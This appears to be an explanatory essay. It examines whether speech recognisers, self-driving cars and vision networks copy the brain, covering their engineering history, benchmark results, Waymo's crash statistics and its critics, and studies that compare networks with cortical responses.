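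The episode is good evidence that experts' explicit knowledge of a human ability can be a poor basis for a machine. This surprised people at the time. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, who heard Jelinek speak in 1984, remembers being certain that Jelinek's approach couldn't be useful.

The IBM episode is much weaker evidence against copying the brain, because nobody in the group had a brain algorithm to try. A grammar describes which sentences people accept, not how neurons pick words out of a stream of sound. The episode doesn't rule out that the brain itself relies heavily on word statistics. The group also kept a good deal of ordinary linguistics, including a pronunciation dictionary and an inventory of about 50 basic speech sounds.

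The group's next project is more damaging to premise 3. In 1987 it began translating French into English with the same formula it had used for speech, choosing the English sentence E with the largest P(E) × P(F | E), where F is the French. One anonymous reviewer rejected the work, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science". But it succeeded, and a formula that works for printed French as well as for sound can't owe much to how the ear works.

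### From hybrid systems to single networks

Engineers measure progress by word error rate. They count the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "the cat sat on the mat" and the system wrote "the cat sat on a hat", the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

The standard hard test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good hidden Markov system had an error rate of 43% in 1995 and that Cambridge University reached 19.3% in 2000. Deep networks later lowered the rate to between 12% and 14% with much simpler systems, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015.

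The deep networks that spread through the field from about 2012 replaced only the part of the old statistical system that matched each slice of sound to a state, and left the rest in place. A network estimates P(state | sound), but the hidden Markov model needs P(sound | state). Engineers use Bayes' rule to convert one into the other, dividing the network's output by how common the state is. The remaining factor, P(sound), is the same for all states, so they can ignore it.

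One component from this period did come from brain research. Neighbouring neurons in the auditory cortex tend to be active together, and Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) imitated this at Microsoft in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They arranged the 512 units of a layer in a 16 by 32 grid and penalised the network during training when a unit's activity differed from the average of its eight neighbours. In one comparison on Switchboard, errors fell from 9.9% to 9.3%, and in another from 10.6% to 9.2%. The comparison properly isolates the benefit of the method, but it did not become a standard part of later recognisers.

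In the third stage, engineers replaced the whole assembly with a single network trained end to end, from sound to text. This training is difficult because a transcript doesn't show when each letter was spoken. Connectionist temporal classification, an early solution, has the network output a letter or a blank for every slice of audio, then merges repeats and removes blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the right text. Because this method treats the outputs as independent, its spelling and grammar are poor. Newer designs also use the text they have already produced.

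OpenAI's Whisper (2022) is of this newer type. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts of varying quality. Whisper has no separate P(W), but the part that writes the text serves much the same purpose by learning which words tend to follow which. Some systems add a ready-made language model, including six of the ten most accurate on Srivastav and colleagues' English list. Because Whisper relies heavily on learned patterns of what people usually say, it sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

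### Attention came from translation

Whisper is a transformer, and transformers also came out of machine translation. In 2014, translation systems used one network to convert a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network to write the translation from that list. They translated long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept a separate list for each word of the original and had the second network use a new mixture of these lists for each word it wrote, a method they called attention. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the part that processed words one at a time and built a translation network mainly from attention. Their transformer could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which made training much faster.

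For every word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of each word j, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values accordingly:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ), output = Σ aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query and each sum runs over all the words. With three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training determines how the network computes the queries, keys and values.

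Zador and colleagues nevertheless trace the attention method to the cortex's selective processing. Bahdanau's account is different. He was looking for a way round the bottleneck and thought of the translation exercises he did at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. So a human activity inspired the method, but no finding about the cortex seems to have been involved.

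The mechanism doesn't fit the claimed principle very well either. A standard transformer scores every pair of words, relevant or not, so it doesn't save processing by being selective. Gros (2025) also notes in *From generative AI to the brain* that neuroscientists usually study how attention changes the activity of sensory areas separately from how the brain generates the controlling signal, whereas a transformer learns both together. Gros adds that scientists do not understand well how attention works at the level of single neurons, which would have made it hard to copy. He does see a partial likeness between a transformer's attention and the way a striking object grabs ours. Stated that generally, the cortical principle may be true of both, but an engineer could not have used it to work out what to build.

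### The "human parity" tests of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched people at transcribing telephone calls. The test had two parts, Switchboard and CallHome, and in the CallHome recordings friends and relatives chat freely. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard, but Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication". To get a more reliable figure, they added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers.

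Saon and colleagues at IBM thought these human scores were poor. They hired three transcribers, who spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. A fourth transcriber then checked the results.

| | Switchboard errors (%) | CallHome errors (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9 | 11.3 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 | Xiong and colleagues |
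| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1 | 6.8 | Saon and colleagues |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 | Saon and colleagues |

Microsoft had measured routine professional work, while IBM had measured something close to the best that people can do. The two measurements differed greatly on CallHome, where the IBM team called parity with its transcribers "a distant dream". Switchboard was also easier for machines than it looked, because 36 of its 40 test speakers appeared in the training data. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported that Microsoft had lowered its Switchboard error rate to 5.1% by August 2017. This equalled the error rate of IBM's best transcriber, though Switchboard was the easier half of the test.

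### Speech systems in 2025 and 2026

The best current systems make very few errors on ordinary recordings. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists an error rate of 1.7% for a system from Alibaba and 4.1% for an older Whisper model. Specialised training matters less than it used to. On an earlier version of this test, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 2.3% for the leader. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* noted that Google had not trained Gemini specifically to transcribe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers are reproducing the brain one function at a time.

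Machines now also beat people in many kinds of noise. De Oliveira and colleagues played noisy English sentences to 20 listeners, who could pause and replay them. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right, while Parakeet got 95.0% and a recent version of Whisper got 94.1%. A small convolutional network that nearly matched people on clean speech got only 58.2%. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the newer systems' success to large amounts of noisy training data and their built-in knowledge of language.

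An earlier study, *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024), compared Whisper with British listeners. Whisper did better in most conditions, with pub noise the one exception, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Outperforms Humans in Understanding Speech*. The University of Zurich reported that when people missed something they tended to write fragments, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gap with something completely wrong. Equal scores therefore don't imply that people and Whisper recognize speech in the same way. Comparisons with the auditory cortex address that question more directly.

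Speech recognition still works less well on unusual voices. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems that had error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech, and four of them left out 26% to 32% of whispered words. In one case, a separate program that detects speech, rather than the recogniser, caused most of the omissions by discarding the whispers. Relaxing its settings cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

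Results on accents are harder to interpret. In *PAREDA* (2026), which uses discussions among language researchers, Whisper's error rate was about 18% for Australian speakers and 10% for Indian speakers. This order is surprising, and differences between individual speakers or topics may explain it. Speeding up the Australian recordings by 50% raised the error rate to 26%.

A Lithuanian experiment tests the effect of training data more cleanly. In *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study*, Jarašiūnas (2026) added 82 hours of dialect recordings to 420 hours of telephone speech, and the error rate on dialect fell from 41.6% to 31.3%. Adding the same amount of other spontaneous speech lowered it only to 40.0%. Part of the gain was in spelling, since the error rate fell less, from 34.2% to 27.8%, when either dialect or standard spelling counted as correct.

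Children's speech is hard to recognize for a similar reason. Their voices are higher, their pronunciation varies more, and there are fewer recordings of them to train on. In 2023 Ahmed Attia and colleagues reduced a medium-sized Whisper model's error rate on American schoolchildren from 13.2% to 8.6% by training it further on children's speech. That model is now old, so the figures are better evidence that further training helps than of today's error rates.

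Low average error rates can also hide serious mistakes. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) tested two systems on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. Both had error rates near 10%, but one got 87.3% of these critical values right and the other 78.8%.

Some of the lowest error rates may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The transcripts of VoxPopuli, a popular collection of speeches from the European Parliament, contain mistakes, and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that some models reproduce them even though the audio contradicts them. The same models transcribed the correct sentences accurately when artificial voices read them, including imitations of the original speakers. Artificial Analysis guards against this problem by using a corrected version of VoxPopuli for a quarter of its score and its own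 recordings for half.

Speech generation is good enough to use as a laboratory tool in such checks. In 2017, listeners rated the naturalness of speech from Google's Tacotron 2 at an average of 4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings. Tacotron 2 first predicted the energy in mel-spaced bands and then turned this into sound, so mel spacing, the one lasting contribution from hearing research, was used to generate speech as well as to recognize it.

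### How much a machine hears

Whisper's original 680,000 hours of training audio would take about 78 years to play without a break. The most powerful model in Patman and Chodroff's study used more than 500 years of speech, according to Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress*. Chodroff said that people reach the same performance "in just a handful of years".

Estimates from day-long recordings of American families suggest that a young child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. At 150 words a minute, that comes to between 1,100 and 3,900 hours of speech by the fifth birthday. Whisper's original training set is at least 170 times as large.

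The comparison is unfair in both directions. Whisper can transcribe speech in nearly a hundred languages, which no five-year-old can do. The child can see who is speaking and what they are pointing at, and starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for the job. But the child learns without transcripts, and machines have come closer to doing the same. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech, wav2vec 2.0 needed only ten minutes of transcribed recordings to reach an error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobooks, with help from a language model trained on text. The unlabelled speech alone was still more than 13 times what the most talked-to of these children hears in five years.

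## Self-driving cars: how they were built and how they perform

Driving is the hardest of the three abilities to reproduce. A speech recogniser only has to work out what somebody said, but a car has to detect what is on the road, predict what other people will do and act before the prediction is certain, and each action changes the situation it faces. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs driverless cars in more than a dozen American cities. Its service is good evidence for premise 2, that machines have reproduced several of the brain's abilities, but weaker evidence for premise 3, that the algorithms came from the brain, because much of a robotaxi has no counterpart in a human driver.

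### From ALVINN to robotaxis

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van. The network took in a camera picture of 30 by 32 pixels and an 8 by 32 grid of distances from a laser scanner. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs, one for each steering direction. Pomerleau trained the network by backpropagation on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

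A later version was trained on about five minutes of a person's driving and reached highway speeds. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the network got no examples of steering back to it, a problem that still affects learned driving. To supply these examples, Pomerleau shifted each picture sideways in software, as though the van had drifted, and paired it with the steering that would correct the drift.

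The next milestone relied much less on neural networks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. In 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a course of roughly 140. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car Stanley won in just under seven hours. DARPA gave the teams the route in advance as a list of GPS coordinates. Stanley used five laser scanners to find safe ground nearby, then used a camera to find ground of the same colour further ahead. Its main methods came from statistics and control engineering.

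Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project that became Waymo. Kurzweil counted Google's cars among the results of studying the brain, but this history links them more closely to the lasers and statistical methods used in Stanley, Stanford's earlier car.

### One decision in a modular system

The classic design splits driving into stages and passes the result of each stage to the next. Suppose that a robotaxi is doing 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) on a city street. A cyclist 30 metres ahead is riding at 5 metres per second towards a parked van. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

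The car first has to detect the cyclist. Its lidar, or laser ranging, sends out pulses of light and times the echoes. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay, so an echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second means the cyclist is 30 metres away. Radar measures speed from the change in the frequency of its echo. Neural networks label the objects in the camera pictures, also using data from the other sensors.

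The car next works out where it is by matching its laser readings to a detailed map that other cars made earlier. It combines this estimate with others, such as satellite positioning, in proportion to their reliability:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. If the satellite position is good to 3 metres and the map match to 0.1 metres, the map match counts 900 times as much.

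The prediction stage then produces several possible futures and a probability for each. It might give the cyclist an 80% chance of swerving around the van and a 20% chance of stopping behind it. These predictions usually come from another network, trained on recordings of how road users moved.

The planner scores each possible path and chooses the one with the lowest score. For example, the score could be 1,000 times the chance of a collision, plus the delay in seconds. Overtaking the cyclist at once, with a 1% risk and no delay, would score 10. Slowing down to follow the cyclist, with a 0.01% risk and a 4-second delay, would score 4.1, so the car would slow down. The factor of 1,000 determines how cautious the car is. Engineers can set such factors by hand or estimate them from human driving.

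Finally, the controller turns the plan into braking and steering. Slowing from 11 to 5 metres per second over 24 metres takes a deceleration of (11² − 5²)/(2 × 24) = 2 metres per second squared. Brakes and road surfaces vary, so the controller keeps measuring the error e between the planned speed and the real one. A common rule makes the correction

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt,

which responds to the present error, the errors accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. The K's are constants that engineers tune. The whole sequence repeats many times a second.

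Mistakes can spread from one stage to the next. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its label for her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

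| Part of the system | Where it came from | Relation to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for camera pictures | Vision research and engineering | Inspired |
| Lidar and radar | Physics | None in a human driver |
| Weighting measurements by reliability | Statistics and control theory | Converged: people weight sight and touch in a similar way |
| Prebuilt map | Surveying | None: animals have neurons that mark places, but each animal learns its own surroundings |
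| Predicting other road users | Neural networks and recorded traffic | Inspired, loosely |
| Comparing possible paths | Computer science | Converged: in rats at a junction, brain activity can run ahead along each route |
| Correcting errors in speed and steering | Ship steering | Inspired by behaviour: Nicolas Minorsky watched helmsmen before publishing the mathematics in 1922 |

This table fits fairly well with DiCarlo's view that brain-like networks transformed driving through visual perception. But perception is the only stage they transformed, and robotaxis also use lasers for it.

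### One network from camera to steering wheel

An end-to-end system replaces the stages with a single network that learns to turn sensor readings into driving commands. Researchers at Nvidia built one in 2016 with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 250,000 weights. It took a picture from a camera behind the windscreen and output 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. Engineers prefer 1/r to r because it is zero on a straight road, where r is infinite.

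The team trained the network on less than 72 hours of human driving, adjusting it to reduce the difference between its steering and the driver's. Nobody labelled lane markings or roads for it. In one road test, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, if each human intervention counts as six seconds. A person still had to handle lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The problem Pomerleau met gets worse the longer a network drives. Suppose the network makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each decision and cannot recover, because its training never included the situation that follows. About εT²/2 of its first T decisions will then be bad ones. At ten decisions a second and ε = 0.0001, that is an average of 18 bad decisions in the first minute, compared with 0.06 if it recovered at once. Nvidia used a solution similar to Pomerleau's, mounting two extra cameras, one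 on the left and one on the right, to show the network what the road looks like from a car that has drifted.

Tesla is the best-known company to take this approach to market. In 2024 it said that an end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Its cars use cameras but no lidar. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. This is a sound argument that cameras can supply enough information for a driver with a human brain, but it doesn't show that engineers know how to train a network to use that information as well.

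End-to-end driving has fewer parts without a biological counterpart, but it isn't a copy of the brain, because its network mixes biology and engineering, as networks for recognising photographs do. The two designs have also become more similar. In late 2025 Waymo described one large model that handles perception, prediction and planning together, with a separate check on the path it produces.

### Waymo's crash record

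Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

The difference is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

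Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then makes two adjustments. The first is for unreported crashes, which federal researchers estimate make up 32% of crashes with injuries. Dividing by 0.68 to correct for this raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

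The second adjustment is for location. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.5, but the benchmark for a robotaxi company that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be 6.5. Waymo's researchers used the same approach in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

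The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, so they did not have to guess how many human crashes went unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

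Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven so little there that this difference means almost nothing.

The San Francisco results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for where Waymo drives. If Waymo keeps to the busier streets, their method understates its advantage. Both methods still show a large advantage in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's estimate and 76% fewer by that of Teoh and colleagues.

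### What critics say of the comparison

Nearly half of Waymo's driving is done without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to injure. For this reason alone, Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across several companies. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

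That greatly changes how severe the crashes appear, but it can't explain why there are so few of them. Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% rarer. Jang's data also support this. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as it was hit, while human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

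The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The human figures exclude freeways but still include other fast roads. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. Liu also wants experiments that control for weather and road conditions, and said researchers lack the raw data. Waymo disputes the last point, since it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes.

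Liu and Koopman both doubt that miles driven on old software are good evidence about new software. Koopman would restart the mileage count after each major update. Applied strictly, this rule would make it almost impossible to establish the safety of any system that keeps improving. But an update can make a car worse, so the six-year average is a better guide to the company's record than to the current software.

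The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right one for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but a lower bar than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo compared its car with such a driver after a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026. A child ran out from behind a tall parked car near a primary school, and the Waymo braked from about 16 mph to 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026) reports that Waymo's own model gave an impact speed of about 14 mph for a fully attentive human. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, that impact would have had more than five times the energy. But the model assumes that the human arrives at the same speed, and a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing a school. Federal investigators are examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough.

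### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is not many. If a car has probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of none in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without a fatal crash, one can say with 95% confidence that the fatal crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with the same confidence that its cars have a lower rate, a company needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

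Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, when Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. They estimated that 100 test cars running day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo had almost covered it by June 2026, partly on trips that passengers paid for. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, because it requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

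Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had nonetheless been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles by January 2026, without being directly responsible for either. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes one of the two, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle. In August, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

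Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated one death per 64 million miles for Waymo, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million, but the two figures count deaths differently. The national figure spreads a death in a collision between two human drivers over the miles of both, while a death in a collision between a human driver and a Waymo counts entirely against Waymo's miles.

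Counting how often a driver is in any fatal crash is fairer. The institute's data for human drivers contain 4,895 such cases in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles, and Waymo was in two. With so few cases, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so these data don't show whether it is higher or lower than the human rate.

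The benchmark also changes how much driving is needed. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. Waymo would then need 578 million miles to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, but only about 286 million to show one below 2.2. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

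### Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

Nobody can make a similar comparison for Tesla. It began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Joseph Young of the Insurance Institute told Zipper in January 2026 that there was not enough data to draw any conclusion about Tesla's service or Amazon's Zoox. Tesla publishes crash figures for the supervised system in its customers' cars, but those figures measure the driver and the software together, because a person is watching the road and can take over. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab in November 2026, a day after its launch in Austin, though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

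There is no good public evidence on whether cameras and an end-to-end network can match Waymo's safety without a human supervising. If they could, that would weaken the case that driving needs lasers and prebuilt maps.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, used lidar and maps as Waymo does, and its history is a reason not to credit a design with one company's results. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her, then pulled over to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. General Motors closed the robotaxi business the following year. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a possible police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate.

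### Remote help and mapped areas

When Waymo's software has trouble interpreting a situation, the car can contact a remote worker, who gives it more information. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles.

How much this matters depends on what the workers do. Waymo says the workers help the car interpret its surroundings, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practice. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, replies that a claim of safety is incomplete without details of the "human babysitting". In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says the cars are "highly automated" but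 not autonomous. The crash record covers the whole service, including these workers. Still, a car that needs help once in 206 miles does nearly all of its driving itself.

Waymo also chooses where to drive. In September 2026 its service areas ranged from about 50 square miles in Dallas to 350 in Phoenix, according to figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the cities in its safety data get hardly any snow.

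Crash data like these can show that a system drives competently in the conditions it has met, but not how it acquired the skill, since hand-written rules and a learning method taken from the brain could produce the same crash rate. They are also poor evidence of whether the skill transfers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 84% below the human rate in Austin and 87% below it in Atlanta, so its method works in new cities. But the company maps each city and tests there before it opens, and the data don't separate what the software could already do from what engineers added. A teenager who has learned to drive in dozens of hours can drive in another city without anyone preparing for the visit.

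### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Freeways are a harder test of transfer, and Waymo has had to stop driving on them twice. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall documents described more than a dozen cases of cars entering construction zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

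On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It still offers rides on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

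The crash data cover only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict them. No failure rate can be calculated from the incidents, because nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed through correctly. But the cars made the same kind of mistake again after a recall meant to fix it, which does count against Waymo.

The mistakes are also unlike those of most human drivers. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which a self-driving car crashes or has to hand over control are routine for a person. Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets and past stopped school buses with their lights flashing, and during a power cut in San Francisco many froze at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. A person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones can usually work out that people are working behind them. Waymo's cars have needed repeated engineering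 to deal with closed lanes, even though they are much better than the average driver at avoiding collisions at junctions.

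## What experiments on brains show about the algorithms

Researchers have to look inside both brains and machines to find out whether a machine sees or hears as a brain does, because crash rates and test scores cannot show this. Their experiments test whether trained networks compute as brains do and whether the whole cortex learns with a single algorithm. If it does, an engineer who copied that algorithm for vision would also have it for everything else the cortex learns.

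### How a network predicts a neuron

Researchers show an animal a set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron fires. They feed the same pictures to a network and record the activity of its units. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so they build a stand-in for each neuron by mixing the units of one layer:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the activities of the units, and the w's and b are numbers chosen to fit the neuron's responses to some of the pictures. The score depends on how well this mixture predicts the neuron's responses to the other pictures.

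A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict the random part. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 comes from differences between the pictures and 4 from chance. Even a perfect model could explain only 60% of the variance. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and researchers estimate it by repeating each picture and checking how consistent the responses are. In this example, a model that explains 30% of the total variance explains half of the explainable variance, and researchers usually report the second figure.

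In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) applied the method to two macaques. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and from 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of its input. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, at varied angles and sizes, on unrelated backgrounds.

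The team then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same pictures. Networks that named the objects more accurately also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks picked at random and 0.78 among those that a search had tuned for accuracy. A more powerful network, which the team found by searching with different objects and backgrounds, explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below its top one explained 51.7% in V4.

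The result is impressive because researchers fitted only the final mixing weights to neurons. A hypothetical model that knew the category of every object matched the neurons less well, so correct answers alone do not explain the match. But the result is a case of convergence, since optimizing for accuracy produced the brain-like features. It also shows nothing about how brains learn. The search adjusted settings such as the number of layers and the range of the random filter weights, but did not train those weights by backpropagation.

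In 2018 Kell, Yamins and colleagues did the same for hearing in *A task-optimized neural network replicates human auditory behavior, predicts brain responses*. They trained a network to identify which of 587 words came in the middle of a two-second clip and which of 41 genres a piece of music belonged to, with background noise added to both. The input imitated how the inner ear processes sound. After trying nearly 200 designs, they chose one in which speech and music share seven layers and then split into separate branches. Different kinds of noise impaired the network and human listeners to a very similar degree (r² = 0.92).

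They then used the network to predict brain scans of people who heard 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. The scans used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. The network explained 69.9% of the explainable variance, compared with 55.1% for a standard model built from fixed sound filters. Its middle layers best matched the primary auditory cortex, and its later layers the regions around it.

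An untrained network with random weights also explained a substantial share, though less than the filter model. Any large layered network computes many mixtures of its input, so some will resemble a neuron's response by chance. A later comparison of many networks, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, found, however, that most trained models predicted brain responses better than the filter model did, and that randomising their weights consistently made the predictions worse.

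### Why a good prediction can come from a different algorithm

A network and a cortex may predict each other's responses because both track what is in the picture, even if they work on different principles. A mercury thermometer likewise predicts the reading of a digital one almost perfectly, because both track the temperature.

They may even track different features that happen to occur together. Suppose every round object in a set of test pictures is also striped. A network that detects only stripes will predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to roundness. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that the usual tests cannot rule this out. They want experiments that test hypotheses by varying one feature at a time, instead of ranking models by how well they predict.

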